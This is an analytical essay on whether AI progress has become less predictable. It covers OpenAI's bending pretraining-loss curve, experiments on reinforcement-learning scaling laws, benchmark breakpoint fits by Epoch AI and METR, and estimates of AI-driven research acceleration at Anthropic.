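The two developers look identical on a chart of loss against release date. Developer B's result doesn't fit the old law, which could have happened in two ways. B may have found a better recipe and forecast 0.743 from small runs, in which case gains from scale are still predictable. Or small runs of the new recipe may also have pointed to 0.814, and the large run's result was unexpected. Only repeated surprises of this second kind would show that the property had been lost. A large run that came out much worse than forecast would be equally relevant, even though it would look like a slowdown.

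OpenAI's chart is the same type as the chart of loss against release date. It omits the compute behind each model and the loss the company forecast beforehand. To find a break in the law, an analyst would need both for each run, along with the small runs behind the forecast. The public record shows that the trend bent, but not whether any of the 13 models surprised OpenAI.

### What could have caused the bend

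OpenAI attributes the steep fall in 2026 mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation, according to a footnote described by The Free Press Journal. GPT-4.5 is evidence for the role of compute. It was a larger model that reached roughly GPT-5.5's loss a year earlier, so a return to bigger pretraining runs would produce a bend without any new discovery. But compute probably cannot explain the whole fall. If the scaling law and the recipe had stayed the same, a sevenfold steeper slope would have required the logarithm of compute to grow seven times as fast. A developer that had been tripling its compute every year would have had to multiply it by more than 2,000 in one year. OpenAI's pretraining compute may have grown much more slowly than threefold a year during the plateau, which would make the required jump smaller, but research probably still contributed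 a good deal.

Better methods usually act like extra compute, but the size of the effect can vary with scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) discusses methods that help little in small runs and much more in large ones. In its made-up example, the mixture-of-experts design makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. Such a method changes the exponent of the law, because effective compute grows faster than physical compute. If the efficiency gain rises steadily between those two scales, effective compute grows in proportion to *C*^1.11, and the exponent of the loss curve becomes about 11% larger, which is small next to a sevenfold change in the trend. A developer that tested such a method only in small runs would underestimate how well its large runs would perform, but by testing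 at several sizes it could fit the new exponent and keep making good forecasts.

The training data may also have changed. Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) point out in *Paloma* that held-out data consists of many domains, each with its own kind of language, though developers commonly report one figure for all of it. Their benchmark therefore measures how well a model fits each of 546 domains. OpenAI's figures cover only its own code. A company that sells coding agents has good reason to put more code in its training data, which would lower the loss on company code even if the model got no better at predicting history books or conversations. OpenAI's success in mathematics suggests that the improvement went beyond code, but reinforcement learning could also explain that success. Loss figures for several kinds of text would show whether the improvement was limited to code.

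A change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, causes a different problem. If a new tokenizer cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the average loss per token rises. A passage with a total loss of 250 has an average loss of 1.00 if it is cut into 250 tokens and 1.11 if it is cut into 225, although the model predicts the passage equally well. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and Zvi mentions a concern that the chart may not correct for this. GPT-4o came out in 2024, so the change cannot have caused a bend in 2026. But it could have hidden some earlier progress, which would make the old slope look too flat and the sevenfold ratio too large.

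Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, suggested reporting loss per byte of text, which does not depend on the tokenizer. Microsoft has tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data, with OpenAI's permission and using the same tokenizer. It scored 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who writes about AI scaling, worries that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. Zvi doubts this but thinks it possible, and he notes that OpenAI admits the held-out set is small. A small set makes the absolute loss unreliable, but it matters less for comparisons between models because every model is tested on the same passages. Reusing the set is a more serious concern. OpenAI says it has tracked progress mainly through held-out loss for years, and repeatedly choosing recipes by their score on one small set may favor recipes that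 suit that set in particular. Microsoft's result is some evidence against this, since its own model reached a similar loss, but it doesn't cover the lowest losses, where the fall was steepest.

AI-assisted research probably didn't start the bend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in March 2026 its agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. A model released in February was probably designed and pretrained months earlier, when the agents were weaker. By October the success rate had doubled to 46%, so AI help could have steepened the later part of the curve, and OpenAI does credit AI with meaningful contributions to the design of its latest models. However, agents could launch training runs without help only 35% of the time, though they did much better at monitoring them.

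Even with more information, it is hard to separate the effects of AI help and compute. METR attributed 80% of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive will also give them more compute for experiments, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below half. In his formula, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI doubles effective labor alone, progress speeds up by a factor of about 1.46. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress doubles, and an observer who ignored the compute would credit AI with the whole gain.

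METR estimates that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing at about twice their earlier pace, according to Zvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This is a different company and a different measure, so the estimate cannot confirm or refute OpenAI's curve. Still, a sevenfold change in the slope of the loss is no reason to think that AI in general is improving seven times as fast.

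More compute and better methods are the most likely main causes of the bend, with changes in the data as a plausible third. With any of these causes, a developer could still roughly predict a large run's loss in advance, so the bend is weak evidence of a departure from language-model-like behavior.

### Why a smooth loss does not make abilities predictable

A perfect forecast of a model's loss would not be enough to predict what the model will be able to do. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) lists tasks on which small models performed at chance and larger ones suddenly did well. GPT-3 models, for example, could hardly do three-digit addition until they reached about 13 billion parameters. The paper calls an ability emergent if nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating the performance of smaller models.

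Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that abilities often seem to emerge suddenly because of how researchers score the task. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long and a model gets credit only if every token is right. If it gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability *p*^10, which is 0.1% at *p* = 0.5, 11% at 0.8 and 60% at 0.95. The underlying skill improves steadily while the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. When the three researchers gave partial credit for nearly correct sums, GPT-3's improvement at arithmetic looked smooth. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities in a large collection of tasks appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

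Their reply shows that an apparent jump may not reflect a jump inside the model, but this is of limited help to forecasters. Users often need the whole answer to be right, since one false step invalidates a proof, so the jump in usefulness is real even if the skill grew smoothly. Partial credit also only helps with abilities that someone has thought to test. Pachocki says that OpenAI doesn't know which abilities will appear between 0.68 and 0.70 and may not be testing for them today.

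Particular loss values are also less firmly tied to particular abilities than the list in OpenAI's post suggests. Zvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results that began at about 0.76 but asks whether the lower loss caused them, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time. The clearest reason for doubt is that the base models' loss changed little from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, while the finished models became far better at mathematics, coding and long tasks. Most of that improvement came from reinforcement learning and other post-training, whose effects pretraining loss does not measure.

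## Controlled experiments on whether reinforcement learning scales predictably

Developers would need a scaling law for reinforcement learning (RL), as well as one for pretraining, to forecast what RL will add to a model. Researchers have looked for an RL scaling law mostly by training small models on problems with checkable answers, fitting a curve to the early part of a run, and testing whether the rest of the run follows it.

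These experiments usually measure the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at held-out problems that are correct. Unlike loss, a pass rate cannot exceed 1, and a model may stop improving well below that. A useful scaling law therefore has to predict both how fast the pass rate rises and where it stops.

### The sigmoid law and the log-linear law

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, proposed a law for a fixed model trained on fixed data:

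R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- R(C) is the pass rate after the model has received an amount C of RL compute.
- R₀ is the pass rate before RL starts.
- A is the ceiling, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited RL compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the pass rate climbs around that midpoint.

The pass rate follows an S-shaped curve, called a sigmoid, when plotted against compute on a logarithmic scale. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then levels off at A.

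Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of R₀ = 0.2 and has a ceiling of A = 0.7, with B = 1 and C_mid = 10,000 GPU-hours (a GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour). After 10,000 GPU-hours it has made half of its possible gain of 0.5, so its pass rate is 0.45. After 30,000 it has made three quarters of the gain, so its pass rate is 0.575.

The rival law is simpler. It says that each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to the pass rate:

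R(C) = R_ref + b × log₁₀(C/C_ref)

Here R_ref is the pass rate at some reference amount of compute C_ref, and b is the gain per tenfold increase. A line through the example's first two points has b = 0.26. It fits those points perfectly and then goes wrong:

| RL compute (GPU-hours) | Sigmoid law | Log-linear law fitted to the first two rows |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.450 | 0.450 |
| 30,000 | 0.575 | 0.575 |
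| 100,000 | 0.655 | 0.71 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.695 | 0.97 |

Soon after a million GPU-hours the line would pass 1, which is impossible, so the log-linear law can only describe part of a run. It is still popular because most runs end before they level off. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, point out that nobody can reliably estimate the ceiling from a run that hasn't come near it, and they derive the log-linear law as an approximation to the sigmoid for such runs.

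### ScaleRL and the 100,000 GPU-hour run

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on their experiments, most of them on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve mathematics problems. They combined the techniques that worked best, most of them already known, into a recipe called ScaleRL. In ScaleRL, some chips generate rollouts while others update the model, and neither group waits long for the other. If the model reasons for too long, the system inserts a message that time is up. The recipe ignores problems on which every attempt got the same score, since those give the model nothing to learn from, and drops problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time. It also calculates the model's last layer at higher numerical precision, because the generating and training software would otherwise compute slightly different probabilities for each token.

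For the main test, the researchers fitted the sigmoid to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a ScaleRL run and forecast the result at 100,000. The run followed the forecast closely. They did the same with Scout, a larger Meta model, fitting the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extending the run to 45,000, and the forecast held again.

This was the first good evidence that RL on language models can be predictable, but the 100,000 GPU-hour test was easier than it sounds. With the constants Khatri and colleagues report for that run (B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909), the model had made about 93% of its total gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would have made about 98% by 100,000. The test mainly showed that the run stayed stable and that the pass rate levelled off at the ceiling the curve predicted.

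Testing the sigmoid's prediction was still worthwhile, because another plausible curve got the ceiling badly wrong. A power law of the kind used for pretraining predicted a ceiling of 1.0 when fitted to the same data from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours, while the sigmoid predicted 0.645. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours instead lowered the power law's prediction to 0.74 and left the sigmoid's unchanged. The real run levelled off near 0.65.

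### Different methods have different ceilings

Three repeats of the same ScaleRL run gave ceilings that differed by at most 0.015, so Khatri and colleagues treat differences below 0.02 as noise. Many changes to the method moved the ceiling more than that. In their baseline recipe, calculating the last layer at higher precision raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. In ScaleRL, letting the model write up to about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 raised it from 0.61 to 0.645, and so did training on larger batches of rollouts. Scout, the larger model, reached a ceiling of 0.71 and overtook the smaller model with a sixth of its RL compute.

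Other changes that practitioners had expected to matter, such as penalizing long answers, mostly affected how fast a run reached its performance ceiling. Some methods learned quickly at first but ended up performing worse than slower ones, so a developer who compares methods only in short runs can pick the wrong one.

The effect of a single change also depends on the rest of the recipe. Removing the higher precision from the finished ScaleRL recipe hardly moved the 8-billion-parameter model's ceiling, although adding it to the baseline had made a large difference. On Scout, the higher precision still helped. This makes it hard to predict how a given improvement will affect a frontier run, where many things change at once.

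### Tests of the rival laws

*Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta's announcement of a model it released in April, reports that the share of training problems the model solved in one attempt grew log-linearly during large-scale RL training, as did the share it solved at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy on problems outside the training data also improved smoothly. This evidence is useful because it comes from a commercial model, while nearly all the other evidence comes from research models. But Meta does not describe making a forecast partway through training and then checking it, and a run can look smooth afterwards even if nobody could have predicted where it would end.

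Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, also found a straight line, and other researchers often group their law with Meta's. The two are different. Tan and colleagues plot the logarithm of the *error*, meaning the share of problems the model gets wrong, against the logarithm of compute:

log(error) = −k × log(C) + E

E is a constant for each model, and k measures how efficiently the model learns. If k were 0.1, each tenfold increase in compute would cut the error by about a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.40 and then to 0.32. The gains shrink as the model improves, and the pass rate can never exceed 1.

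They trained 63 models from the Qwen2.5 family, with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, on more than 50,000 mathematics problems. They fitted their law to the models with up to 32 billion parameters and accurately predicted how fast the 72-billion-parameter model would learn. This was a new kind of test, because Khatri and colleagues had only predicted the later part of a run from its beginning. Learning efficiency grew with model size but began to flatten after 32 billion parameters. The law also fitted models from Meta's Llama 3 family.

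However, a law of this form implies that every model would eventually solve every problem, whereas the runs in Khatri and colleagues' experiments levelled off at pass rates between about 0.6 and 0.7. A close fit to runs that stopped before levelling off cannot show which law is right. To tell the laws apart, researchers have to fit them to the same run, keep training, and check which one predicts the later pass rates.

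Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared forecasts from the sigmoid and the log-linear law. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter model on mathematics and another on mathematics plus some coding problems. They fitted both laws to the first 200 training steps, then continued training to step 350, by which point the runs had used almost twice as much compute. Over the first 200 steps, the two laws were often nearly indistinguishable. After that, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear forecast. The run with coding problems levelled off and followed the sigmoid better, and the log-linear law increasingly overestimated its scores.

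Forecasts on mathematics benchmarks held up in both runs. Forecasts for coding and planning were much less reliable, and single benchmarks were noisier than the average of all of them. Some of this is expected, since the models trained mostly on mathematics, and the same experiments found that such training can help or harm performance on other tasks. Still, a good forecast on the training domain does not guarantee a good forecast of how a model will perform for users.

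### How pretraining affects the RL curve

Shen and colleagues tested whether pretraining loss can predict how well RL will work. Doing this at full scale would be too expensive, so they trained small models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on records of human chess games. They then fine-tuned the models on examples of reasoning written as chess moves and used RL to train them on chess puzzles. Because they controlled every stage, they could vary the amounts of pretraining and RL separately.

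Models with lower pretraining loss did better after RL, and this relationship grew stronger with more RL compute. At the largest amount of RL compute, the models' order by pretraining loss almost matched their order by puzzle score (rank correlation 0.99). More pretraining data also made the models improve faster during RL. A 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed a similar pattern.

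If this carries over to frontier models, the loss records that OpenAI published also give some information about the results of RL. RL compute would still matter, since the puzzle score depended on it too. In these experiments, the best share of compute to use for RL also grew with the total budget. A developer that moves compute toward RL as its budget grows may therefore just be following an ordinary scaling law.

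### Forecasting over longer distances

*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (Zheng, Lyle and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, tested much longer forecasts on agents that play computer games. These agents are not language models and have no pretraining. The researchers fitted a scaling law to runs with up to 10^17 operations, then trained agents with 100 times as much compute.

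Their forecasts worked only when they measured agents by Elo, the rating system used in chess. The games' own scores extrapolated poorly because points do not rise evenly as an agent gets better. To calculate the Elo ratings, the researchers compared every pair of agents on the same set of game levels and counted how often each scored higher. Elo rose in proportion to the logarithm of compute. At 100 times the compute used for the fit, the forecasts were about 80 Elo points too high in both games, so an agent as good as forecast would have beaten the real one about 61% of the time.

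In smaller runs on one of the games, Craftax, a larger network beat a smaller one at 10^14 operations, lost to it at 3 × 10^14, and won again at 10^15. The researchers think the agents were switching from fighting enemies to entering a dungeon, which gives more reward. Swapping one skill for another does not need a bigger network, so the smaller one benefited from seeing more of the game for the same compute. The researchers doubt that one scaling law can cover every RL environment.

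| Experiment | Fitted to | Tested at | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | 50,000 GPU-hours | 100,000 GPU-hours | Close match |
| Khatri and colleagues, Scout | 16,000 GPU-hours | 45,000 GPU-hours | Close match |
| Tan and colleagues | Models up to 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters | Close match |
| Cheng and colleagues | 200 steps | 350 steps | Good in mathematics, unreliable in coding and planning |
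| Zheng and colleagues, game agents | 10^17 operations | 10^19 operations | Elo about 80 points too high |

OpenAI forecast GPT-4's pretraining loss from runs that used thousands of times less compute, while the published forecasts for RL on language models extend only two or three times beyond their data. RL is therefore currently the less predictable part of training. As developers rely on it more, gains from scale could become harder to predict, even if every run follows its curve.

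### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

Performance can improve predictably with RL compute and still improve slowly. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord compared two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One showed how the model's score on a mathematics exam rose with RL compute, and the other showed how it rose when the trained model thought for longer. The score rose about half as steeply with RL compute as with thinking time, so 10,000 times as much RL compute gave roughly the same improvement as 100 times as much thinking. Ord estimated that RL compute would have to grow about a millionfold to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next.

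He thought developers had already made one increase of roughly that size, which was cheap because RL started as a tiny part of the training budget. Once RL costs about as much as pretraining, another millionfold increase is unaffordable, so he expected this source of progress to run out soon.

Epoch AI replied that the data are thin and that RL has become more efficient. Both objections seem right. Ord's slope comes from one model on one exam, and the ScaleRL experiments show that changes of method can raise both the ceiling and the speed of learning, so a slope measured on a 2024 recipe is a poor guide to what a 2026 recipe gets from the same compute. But Ord's basic point about compute still holds. Under the log-linear law, each further step takes ten times as much compute as the last, and under the sigmoid law the steps also get smaller.

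If Ord is right, developers will have less reason to keep expanding RL, so AI would be less likely to depart from language-model-like behavior through RL. His argument is no reason to think gains from scale have become unpredictable, since slow gains at a known rate are easy to forecast.

### What a break would look like

The clearest sign of a break would be a stable recipe whose results stop following its fitted curve. For example, a developer might use a recipe for several runs, each ending within 0.02 of the forecast made halfway through. If the next run used the same model and data but ended 0.10 above or below its forecast, and repeat runs did the same, the recipe would no longer be predictable. The repeats are needed because a single such result could be a software error.

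A performance ceiling that rises for no known reason would be another sign. Ceilings often rise because of larger models, longer reasoning or better numerical precision. It would be more worrying if a run that had levelled off started improving again and the developer could find no change that explained it. The model might have found a new way of solving problems that was not evident earlier in the run.

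Several ordinary events could look like a break from predictable scaling. In the worked example, the run followed the sigmoid exactly, but a forecast from the log-linear law would be 0.055 too high at 100,000 GPU-hours, almost three times the margin of error. A change in the training objective can also produce a sudden shift. Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning. On some tests, the model first improved by thinking longer, then abruptly learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, and then began to lengthen its answers again. Meta calls this a phase transition, but the penalty is an obvious cause.

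Some RL recipes never followed a predictable curve. Khatri and colleagues' baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of its answers exceeded the length limit. One alternative method sometimes collapsed mid-training. Restarting from an earlier version fixed this for the smaller model, but the collapses kept recurring on Scout. These failures show that RL is difficult to get right, but they are not evidence that a predictable process has become unpredictable, because there was no reliable forecast to begin with.

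### What small open experiments can show about frontier runs

Khatri and colleagues' largest run used as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek's RL training of R1-Zero, and on newer chips. But frontier developers now train much larger models, often as agents that work through long tasks with many steps. Khatri and colleagues list that kind of training as future work, and Cheng and colleagues' forecasts were least accurate for coding and planning. Forecasts for frontier agents will probably be less accurate than those for mathematics problems, though nobody has published a test of this.

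Small experiments are better at showing what can cause a change in the curve. If a laboratory's new model has a much higher ceiling, outsiders can see from the ScaleRL results that a larger model or a longer reasoning limit might explain it. The chess experiments can separate the effect of pretraining from that of RL, which is nearly impossible with a commercial model whose training data and recipe are secret.

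Controlled experiments cannot show whether any particular frontier run followed its predicted curve. As with pretraining loss, checking that would require the developer's own forecast, which would take little extra work to record because a large training run already produces the data for the fit.

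## Benchmark trends and how to tell a real break from noise

Pretraining loss doesn't capture what reinforcement learning (RL) adds, and the published RL forecasts are based mostly on research models. Benchmarks measure the finished model, however it was trained, and anyone with access to the model can run them. A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress because models soon approach its top score, so researchers combine many benchmarks into one index, plot the best score over time and look for a change in slope.

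### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

Epoch AI builds its index, the ECI, with item response theory, a statistical method that examiners use to compare students who took different exams. The method estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each test at the same time. Epoch spells out the formula for a similar index of mathematics questions in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026):

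probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. On a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, models with abilities of 0, 1 and 2 succeed 50%, 73% and 88% of the time, respectively. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, Epoch can compare two models that took different tests, as long as other models link those tests.

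The ECI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch leaves out models with fewer than four benchmark results, but the estimates are still imprecise, especially for older models. GPT-4's score of 126 has a 90% interval from 121 to 130, a range equal to about a year and a half of progress at the pace of that time.

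### Fitting a breakpoint

To test whether progress had sped up, Epoch AI took 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025 and kept only those that set a new record. This left 17 points. It then fitted two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint *T*:

score = *s* + *b* × *t* + *c* × max(0, *t* − *T*)

Here *t* is time, *s* is the starting level, *b* is the slope before the breakpoint *T*, and *b* + *c* is the slope after it. The speed-up is the ratio (*b* + *c*)/*b*. Epoch tried 5,000 candidate breakpoints, found the best pair of lines for each, and kept the one with the smallest sum of squared errors.

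The best date was 8 April 2024. The slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year, a ratio of 1.85.

Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so a better fit does not by itself show a bend. Epoch used two standard criteria that penalize extra parameters, and both favored the bent line, by factors of about 13.5 and 5.7. Epoch also randomly resampled the data 2,000 times, and the bent line was favored in 90% of the samples under one criterion and about 80% under the other. The 90% interval for the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one was 1.3 to 3.1. There probably was a speed-up, but 17 points are too few to distinguish a modest one from a tripling.

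The date needs more caution. Its interval runs from March 2023 to August 2024, ending before OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, although Epoch considers those models the likely cause. The date may be too early because the fit requires the two lines to meet. In a later analysis with data to September 2026, Epoch AI fitted separate lines to the two kinds of model, which gave the slopes of 14 and 6 points a year mentioned earlier. On the day the first reasoning models came out, their line was already about 4.7 points above the other one. Extended backwards, the lines cross in early February 2024. A fit that doesn't allow a jump has to bend early to reach the higher scores, so the fitted date can come months before the cause of the change.

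### Three metrics that sped up and one that did not

*Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight kinds of curve on four metrics. Epoch fitted each curve to the earlier data, used it to predict later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the test. This test is harder to pass than fitting all the data at once, because a flexible curve that follows past noise will predict later scores badly.

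The ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index all showed strong evidence of acceleration. Across the three, the best predictions came from fitting separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, with a one-time jump between the lines and a slope two to three times steeper for reasoning models. Several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate.

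The exception was WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual datasets. A single straight line fitted its scores best. Epoch attributes this to the benchmark giving models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a real bend in the trend.

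The three metrics that sped up mostly measure programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and developers can easily use RL. Progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

### Why METR's time horizons became hard to read

METR's time horizons are measured in hours of human work, so they seem to avoid the abstract scale of an index. Using its breakpoint method, Epoch found a 40% speed-up in this series in October 2024.

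The estimate is only reliable if METR's test set contains enough tasks that the model fails, and METR ran short of such tasks as models improved. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that the model had a time horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes in late 2025, with an interval from 1.8 to 20.4 hours, and that METR thought the upper end was probably noise. The full interval spans about three and a half doublings, or 14 months of progress if horizons double every four months, roughly the recent pace.

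METR added longer tasks in January 2026, but the models soon caught up with those too. In February, Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* warned that small changes to the tests could have meaningfully shifted the noisy result for Claude Opus 4.6. METR now considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so it could give only a lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview.

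Whether a model appears to break the trend can also depend on the required success rate. Opus 4.5's time horizon fell to 27 minutes when METR required 80% success, about the same as for older models. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd found that Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend at 50% success and on or just below it at 80%. Neither result was strong evidence that the trend had changed.

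### One high point: Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, called AECI, which includes internal benchmarks, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's. Anthropic's models followed a straight line on AECI until April 2026, when the company announced Claude Mythos Preview.

Anthropic calculated the speed-up with different breakpoints. With the break at Opus 4.5, from November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a ratio of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, from February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a ratio of 4.28.

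Most of this difference comes from how the ratio works when there is hardly any data after the break. Anthropic's line through its record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it. Suppose the new line starts on the old one at some date and has to reach Mythos Preview. The closer that date is to Mythos Preview, the steeper the new line must be:

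| Start of the new line | New slope (points a year) | Ratio to the old slope |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months before Mythos Preview | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| 4.5 months before, about when Opus 4.5 came out | 29.1 | 2.1 |
| 2 months before, about when Opus 4.6 came out | 48.4 | 3.6 |

This is simpler than Anthropic's fit, so the ratios differ from Anthropic's, but the pattern is the same. Any ratio from 1.4 to 3.6 is compatible with one model at one height.

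A single high point can still show that the model is unusual. In April 2026, the 90% band around Epoch's public trend reached about 4.6 points above the line. If the scatter on Anthropic's index is similar, a score 5.8 points above the line is unlikely to be ordinary fluctuation. Anthropic would have needed about five months to gain 5.8 points at the old pace.

We can't tell from Mythos Preview's score alone whether the pace of progress has changed. The score may reflect a one-time jump, for example because Anthropic trained a larger model, with progress then continuing at the old rate. Or the rate may have doubled. After a one-time jump, later models would stay about 5.8 points above the old trend line. If the rate doubled, they would be 5.7 points above it after five months and 13.6 points above it after a year. The two possibilities look almost identical at first, so only later models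 can distinguish them.

Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which scored only about 1.0 above the old line, within the error bars. This looks like evidence for a one-off step, but it did not affect the slope ratio, because the calculation uses only models that set a new record. Fits of this kind keep a strong model in the data permanently but leave out an ordinary model released just after it. However, Opus 4.7 may have been a smaller model than Mythos Preview, in which case its score is weak evidence of how fast Anthropic's best models were improving.

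Anthropic reported the change in slope and added that it did not know whether the trend would continue.

### Anthropic's test for acceleration caused by AI

A bend in the index does not show what caused it, and the cause matters to Anthropic. The Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's public safety rules, includes a threshold called "dramatic acceleration", which is a sustained doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic wants to know whether AI systems doing research caused the doubling, since AI that speeds up its own development could speed it up further.

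For Mythos Preview, Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances and concluded that AI had not significantly helped them. Anthropic acknowledged that this was its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the advances were secret.

Anthropic also used staff productivity to estimate how much AI was speeding up progress. In an informal poll, technical staff reported that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Because progress also depends on computing power for experiments, Anthropic estimated that the overall speed-up was less than twofold. A twofold speed-up would require staff to be about forty times as productive, roughly ten times the uplift it had observed.

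To check how much depends on this conversion, we can assume that progress grows as a power of effective labor while compute stays fixed. Anthropic's statement then implies an exponent of about 0.19. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that a fourfold gain would speed up progress by about 1.75 times, which implies 0.40, and the formula from Tadepalli discussed earlier uses 0.55. The table applies all three exponents to the Mythos Preview poll and to polls from October 2026, in which staff reported a gain of about twelvefold from Anthropic's best internal model.

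| Exponent on labor | Speed-up if staff are 4 times as productive | Speed-up if staff are 12 times as productive |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 (implied by Anthropic) | 1.30 | 1.60 |
| 0.40 (implied by Greenblatt) | 1.75 | 2.73 |
| 0.55 (Tadepalli) | 2.14 | 3.92 |

The same poll can therefore put Anthropic above or below its threshold. The polls are also weak evidence. When METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report, it objected that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that METR also treated the twelvefold figure as very weak evidence, because staff answered with little effort and one person's gain does not carry over to the whole company.

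Anthropic's later estimates varied. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed less certainty in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In September the system card for Opus 5.5 put the speed-up at 1.5 or more, and the later card for Haiku 5.5 put it at 1.7.

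### METR's finding that the pace had doubled

METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026, after its staff had worked with Anthropic's internal data for eleven weeks and interviewed about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

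Their estimate from AECI alone was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and it depends on models that outsiders have never seen. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October. As Zvi points out, someone looking only at released models can still argue that there was one step at Mythos and no change in the rate afterwards. The unreleased models make that argument much harder to sustain. Mythos Preview alone couldn't show whether the trend had jumped once or become steeper, but several later models well above the old line can.

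The size of the change is less certain. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its progress, making its recent gains look too large, which would weaken the case for a doubling. Alternatively, its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models, which would make comparisons between companies misleading.

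METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI but thought other factors played a large role in late 2025. If AI accounts for 80% of the gain in the 1.9 figure, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. That is less than a doubling, though a doubling is well within the uncertainty. Anthropic judged the same month that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed its threshold for automated research, but Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed it.

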